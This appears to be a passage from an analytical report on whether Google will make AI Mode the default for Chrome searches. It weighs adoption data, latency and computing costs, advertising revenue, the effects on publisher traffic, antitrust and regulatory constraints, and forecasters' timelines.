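Google's later figures don't show how large AI Mode has become. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Sundar Pichai said in October that AI features were driving the strongest annual growth in search queries in five years, and that AI Mode queries were still about three times as long as traditional ones. The growth he described was for all of Google Search. If Google counts each follow-up question as a query, the total may also rise without people having more things to look up. If AI Mode's share had kept doubling every quarter from 0.34%, it would now be a little under 3%.

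Forrester argues that a billion people have tried AI Mode and "almost none of them have made it the place they start". This is some evidence against a switch, because Google has spent more than a year showing AI Mode buttons to people who mostly go on searching as before. But it doesn't show that they would dislike AI Mode as a default. Most people leave defaults alone, and many of those who never click the button may never have thought about it. AI Mode's growth makes it a more plausible default every quarter, but also means that Google can get more people to use it without the risk of a switch.

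### Searches for a place

About 44% of Google searches are navigational, meaning that the user names the site they want to reach, according to Search Engine Journal. With the June flag on, these searches would have started an AI conversation before the user reached the site.

Some of those users might have wanted an answer. Search Engine Journal has seen more AI Overviews on searches for brand names, and cites research by the analyst Kevin Indig suggesting that many people who search for them are still gathering information. Someone who types a hotel's name may want its booking page or want to know whether the hotel is any good. But a paragraph about a bank doesn't help a customer who wants to log in.

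That customer would also have to wait for the written answer. In an April 2026 podcast interview described by the marketing site I Love SEO, Pichai said that teams within Search work to latency budgets of 10 to 30 milliseconds. A team that saves three milliseconds can use half of that time for new features, and users get the other half as faster loading. Search had become more than 35% faster in five years this way, even as Google added AI to it. A model takes much longer to write several paragraphs than these teams save, so making AI Mode the default would reverse years of speed gains for the people who least need a written answer.

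Google could avoid most of this by sending only some searches to AI Mode. Search Engine Journal expects "longer, more conversational queries" to go straight there eventually, while local searches lead to maps and news searches keep their block of top stories. This would fit Liz Reid's remark in May that people could let Google decide what kind of page they needed. A partial switch is much more plausible than the June flag, though Google has not announced one.

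### What it would cost to answer every Chrome search

Search Engine Journal cites an estimate by the AI company Hugging Face that generating text takes about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. The estimate covers energy rather than money, and it doesn't compare AI Mode with the results page. Google doesn't publish the cost of an AI Mode answer, so the range in this example is a guess.

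Google said in 2025 that it handles 5 trillion searches a year. Suppose that figure still holds and half of those searches, or 2.5 trillion, start in Chrome's address bar or New Tab search box. Chrome is the most widely used browser, but many people search in Safari, in the Google app or on Google's homepage, so the true share could be quite different. Suppose too that each of these Chrome searches would cost between 0.1 and 1 cent more to answer in AI Mode.

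The last column of the table compares the cost with advertising revenue. Google's search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year, or roughly 5 cents per search. Chrome's half comes to $127 billion.

| Extra cost per search | Extra cost per year | As a share of Chrome's search revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| 0.3 cents | $7.5 billion | 6% |
| 1 cent | $25 billion | 20% |

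Alphabet, Google's parent company, could afford any of these sums. Its operating income was $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Exempting the 44% of searches that are navigational would cut the middle estimate to $4.2 billion. Google already pays to generate an AI Overview for many ordinary searches, which reduces the extra cost of a switch, but follow-up questions would increase it.

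The table also shows that lost advertising revenue could easily matter more than computing costs. At a computing cost of 0.3 cents per search, the two would be equal if AI Mode earned just 6% less than the results page.

A shortage of hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the money. In the April interview, Pichai said supply was Google's binding constraint. He listed silicon wafers first, then memory, data-centre permits and electricians, and said he personally reviewed each week how Google divided its computing power among projects. Chips that are answering searches in AI Mode, including searches from people trying to log in to their bank, can't serve Google Cloud customers at the same time. Google Cloud rents out computing power and AI services, and its revenue rose 103% in the third quarter.

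This obstacle is shrinking. Pichai said that Google's lighter Flash models deliver 90% of the capability of the Pro models at a fraction of the cost. In March 2026, Google's researchers also published TurboQuant, a method that lets a model keep track of a conversation with a sixth of the memory. If costs keep falling, the cost of computing will become a weak reason to keep the results page, and the case for or against a switch will depend mostly on ads.

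### What an AI Mode search earns

For most of the year, Alphabet's results suggested that AI was good for the search business. Search revenue grew 17% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*. It grew 19% in the next quarter, and Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews and were "coming back to Search more". In *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) reported 17% growth and "one seamless search experience" across the two features.

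In the third quarter, search revenue growth fell to 12%, even though queries grew at their fastest rate in five years. Search revenue was $63.35 billion, about $1.6 billion less than analysts expected. *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) reported that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that fast growth in AI Mode queries had played a part "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". This is the best evidence so far of what holds Google back, because it comes from an executive with every reason to play the problem down.

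Schindler gave three other causes. Exchange rates were the largest single one. Some Asian retailers had cut their advertising after the EU ended a customs exemption for cheap imports, and spending had returned to normal after the football World Cup. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, added that growth was measured against a strong quarter in 2025. Forrester estimates that exchange rates explain one or two points of the five-point fall in growth between the second and third quarters. He argues that AI Mode is the only cause that will grow, because Google is expanding it.

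He is right that the other causes should fade, but AI Mode's low earnings may be temporary too. Google only introduced ads inside AI Mode's answers in May 2026, including formats in which Gemini writes the ad around the user's question. A longer question could make an ad more valuable, because someone who asks for a quiet London hotel near a Tube station with a cot in the room has told an advertiser much more than someone who types "best hotels in London". Forrester expects the gap to last only until ads inside the answers catch up.

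A large effect on revenue is also hard to reconcile with the panel data. If AI Mode's share doubled every quarter from 0.34%, it handled a little over 1% of searches in the third quarter. Even if those searches earned nothing and replaced ordinary searches of average value, they would have reduced revenue growth by only about one percentage point. So either the effect was small, AI Mode is larger than the panel data suggest, or people are using it for the searches that advertisers pay most for. Schindler didn't say how large the effect was.

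If people do use AI Mode for the most valuable searches, a switch would be especially expensive. Search Engine Journal's column includes a results page for "best hotels in London" with no AI Overview. The column says the query seems well suited to a longer conversation, and concludes that "money still matters". I Love SEO reports that AI Overviews appear less often on shopping and finance searches than on health searches, where the marketing firm BrightEdge found them on 88% of the queries it tracked. I Love SEO attributes the difference partly to caution about ad revenue. Both explanations are interpretations, but they fit Schindler's remark.

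On 29 October, the day after the results came out, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, cutting its market value by about $482 billion. It was their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). Search was not the only reason, as Alphabet had also spent $9.07 billion more cash than it took in, when analysts had expected a gap of about $2.7 billion. A switch in Chrome would raise AI Mode's share of searches from a few per cent to around half, and Google would have to explain that to investors who had just heard that AI Mode searches earn less. Google kept building the advertising business it would need for a switch, putting ads in AI Mode in 10 more countries that same week.

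Some coverage made the damage to search advertising sound worse than it was. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relayed a New York Times report that search ads had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This was mainly because Cloud doubled. If Cloud had not grown at all, search would still have brought in about 57% of the total. Landymore also wrote that fewer users were clicking on ads, but paid clicks rose 8% in the quarter and the price of each rose 4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together those increases come to about 12%, which matches the growth in search revenue. Click growth did slow, as it was 11% over the first nine months as a whole. Some advertisers are also spending less. One marketer told the Times that he had cut a client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500.

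Subscriptions could make up for some of the lost advertising. In May, Pichai said he was confident about combining the two because economic value was "always a function of the total value you're giving users", according to Search Engine Journal. Google had more than 325 million consumer subscriptions across its services at the end of 2025. But the part of the company that sells subscriptions and devices took in $48 billion that year, compared with $224.5 billion from search. It would have to nearly double its revenue to replace a fifth of what search brings in.

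Search Engine Journal's columnist thinks Google might put AI Mode into a paid bundle with its other AI products. That would make a switch less likely, because Google can't easily charge for AI Mode and also send every search to it. It could do both if it kept a free version for everyone and sold a better one, as it already does with its stronger models.

### What would happen to websites

Publishers worry about a switch because people who read an AI answer rarely go on to visit a website. The most reliable measurement comes from Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. About 1% of users clicked a link inside the summary, according to I Love SEO.

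Pew watched what people did instead of asking them, and it doesn't sell SEO services. But it compared different searches, not the same searches with and without a summary. Google tends to add summaries to questions, and a question such as "how many ounces in a pound" might get few clicks either way. The summaries probably caused much of the gap in clicks, but Pew's comparison can't show how much.

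AI Mode appears to send people to websites even less. Similarweb found that between 1.6% and 2.5% of AI Mode queries led to a visit to another site, against 17% to 19% of traditional searches, a fall of at least 85%. Semrush, another marketing data company, found in September 2025 that 93% of AI Mode searches ended without a click, compared with a general figure of about 60% for traditional searches. The companies clearly count clicks differently, but on either count AI Mode reduces them by more than four-fifths.

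A switch would probably reduce visits to websites by less than this suggests. People now choose AI Mode when they want an explanation, and once they have it, they often have no reason to click. After a switch, AI Mode would also receive searches from people who want to log in to their bank, and nearly all of them would click. The sites that lose visits would mainly be those whose business is answering questions or comparing products.

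The remaining clicks would also go to different sites. SE Ranking, which makes SEO software, found in August 2025 that only 14% of the pages AI Mode cited ranked in the top ten of the ordinary results. A hotel guide that had spent years reaching third place for "best hotels in London" could lose most of its visitors after a switch, and AI Mode might not cite it.

Users may not welcome the change either. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports on a study that tracked more than 1,000 people and found that Google's AI search sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked it. Pichai says Google's long-term measurements show the opposite reaction. Google has far more data than any outside researcher, but it chooses which results to publish.

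Google needs these websites because AI Mode bases its answers on their pages. If a switch put many of them out of business, or led them to block Google's models from using their pages, the answers would get worse. Google has more reason to worry about this than a year ago, because every website can now keep its pages out of AI answers without leaving Search.

### What courts and regulators would allow

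Writers connect the June flag with the US search case more often than with any other legal threat. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 the court set out remedies that bar exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also can't make its payments to a partner depend on keeping one of these products as the default for more than a year. According to Gadget Hacks, a feature that redirects every address-bar search into AI Mode "sits precisely in the category of default-setting behavior" that concerned the court.

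The rules that Gadget Hacks describes don't seem to affect a switch in Chrome, because they restrict Google's deals with other companies, such as phone makers and browser developers. Google owns Chrome, so it wouldn't need a contract to change what Enter does there, and the user's search engine would still be Google. The rules would matter if Google wanted Apple to send searches from Safari to AI Mode. Google could pay Apple for this, but it couldn't demand exclusivity or tie the payment to a default lasting several years.

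The court also declined to order several things that would have made a switch harder. In a newsletter that week, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) called the ruling "clearly a win for Google". He pointed out that Google didn't have to sell Chrome, as the Justice Department had asked, or show users a screen for choosing a search engine. It could also go on paying Apple about $20 billion a year. Google did have to give rival search engines some of its search data.

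The case is now on appeal, and Forrester mentions a brief from a bipartisan group that wants tougher remedies. If the courts eventually forced Google to sell Chrome, the new owner would decide where searches went. No rule forbids the switch, but the appeal is also a reason for Google to wait. The judge wrote at length about generative AI as a new source of competition in search. If Google used its browser to move hundreds of millions of people into its own AI product during the appeal, the government could argue that Google was extending its old monopoly to the new market.

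In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a conduct requirement, a binding rule on how Google must treat publishers. Google must let them keep their content out of its AI answers and out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training an AI model. Google went further than the rule required. By 31 August, it had given every website in the world a setting that removes its pages from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Getting Indexed No Longer Means Getting Visited* (Forrester, 2026).

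This requirement doesn't forbid a switch either, but a switch would remove much of its value. A newspaper that opts out now still appears among the links on the results page. If Chrome searches opened in AI Mode, it would be missing from the first thing most people saw, so few publishers could risk opting out. Search Engine Journal already doubts that the opt-out gives publishers much bargaining power unless many of them use it together. The CMA designed the rule to strengthen publishers' position, so it would have good reason to step in if Google made opting out too damaging.

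The EU's rules are the hardest to apply to a switch. Its Digital Markets Act forbids Google from ranking its own services above competitors' in search results. Sending searches to AI Mode by default wouldn't necessarily break that rule, since AI Mode is itself a way of showing search results. But an AI answer that steered people looking for a hotel towards Google's own travel service could break it, and would be harder to miss if everyone saw it. In December 2025, the European Commission also opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers on unfair terms. The investigation concerns the content and payment for it, not where searches are sent. The EU fined Google about €3 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology, which has no direct bearing on a switch.

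Google could therefore probably switch Chrome's default now without breaking a specific order in any of these places. The legal risk is how courts and regulators would respond, and it is probably greatest in Europe. Forrester expects any switch to start in the US, with the UK and EU following at least a year later.

### When forecasters expect a switch

After Logan Kilpatrick said "soon" in September 2025, PPC Land forecast that AI Mode would become the default within 12 to 18 months. This forecast will expire before the others. The first 12 months have passed without a switch, and the forecast will have failed if pressing Enter still leads to the results page at the end of March 2027. It already looks unlikely to come true, since Kilpatrick said within days that he was not saying AI Mode was replacing main Search, as Rijo notes.

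Forrester (2026), in *Three Predictions for 2027*, expected the results page to last through 2027 as a "legacy interface" while the decisions that matter moved elsewhere. A switch before the end of 2027 would refute the prediction about the results page. The prediction about decisions is harder to test because nobody outside Google can count how many decisions people make in AI answers. Forrester admits in the article's full title that readers won't be able to check the predictions.

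In the April interview, Pichai said he expected 2027 to be "a big year" for agents, AI programs that carry out tasks. He said that many searches for information would become tasks that Search completes for the user, and described Search as an "agent manager". He gave no date for changing which page an ordinary search opens.

Forrester's main forecast is that by 2028 to 2030, the results page will no longer be Google's first response to most queries, though people who want it will still be able to reach it in one step. He points out that Google already has a place for it in the text-only Web filter, which has existed since May 2024, so Google would only have to change which view loads first. He also relies on the spread of AI Overviews, which according to Similarweb appeared on 43% of US searches in May 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Queries have also become 5.4% longer on average since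 AI Mode arrived, which makes an AI answer more likely.

The argument about the Web filter is convincing, but it shows only that a switch would be easy to build, which was already clear from the June flag. The dates depend much more on how fast people take up AI Mode, which had 0.34% of searches in early 2026. If that share doubled every quarter, it would reach half of all searches around the end of 2027. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in the autumn of 2029, inside Forrester's window, and if it doubled once a year, in 2033. New products rarely double every quarter for long, so the middle case is reasonable, but the current figures don't strongly favour it over the slowest one. Google could also change the default before half of all searches had moved to AI Mode by choice.

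His forecast is hard to fulfil because it covers "most" searches. If navigational searches remain 44% of the total and Google keeps sending them to a page of links, as it probably should, it would have to send about nine in ten of the rest to an AI answer to change the first response to more than half of all searches. Switching only long questions would be a major change to Search, but it would not fulfil the forecast. AI Overviews that open in full above the links wouldn't either, because the user would still be on the results page.

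Forrester's forecast will be wrong if Google makes the switch before 2028, or if the results page is still the first response to most searches at the end of 2030. He thinks money is the reason Google hasn't switched already, so Alphabet's results should offer clues well before then. If Google's executives are still telling investors in late 2028 that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, after more than two years of selling ads in it, the main condition for his forecast will not have been met. If they report that the gap has closed, a switch will become much more likely and may come sooner than he expects.

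Search Engine Journal's columnist also suspects that AI Mode will become the default for most people and for "a significant number of searches", once Google has worked out the advertising and reduced the running costs. The column gives no date, so the prediction can't be disproved. It reasonably argues that Google is unlikely to "flick the switch" on an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year while the alternative is so untested, particularly if Google thinks its competitors are too short of money to force it to change.
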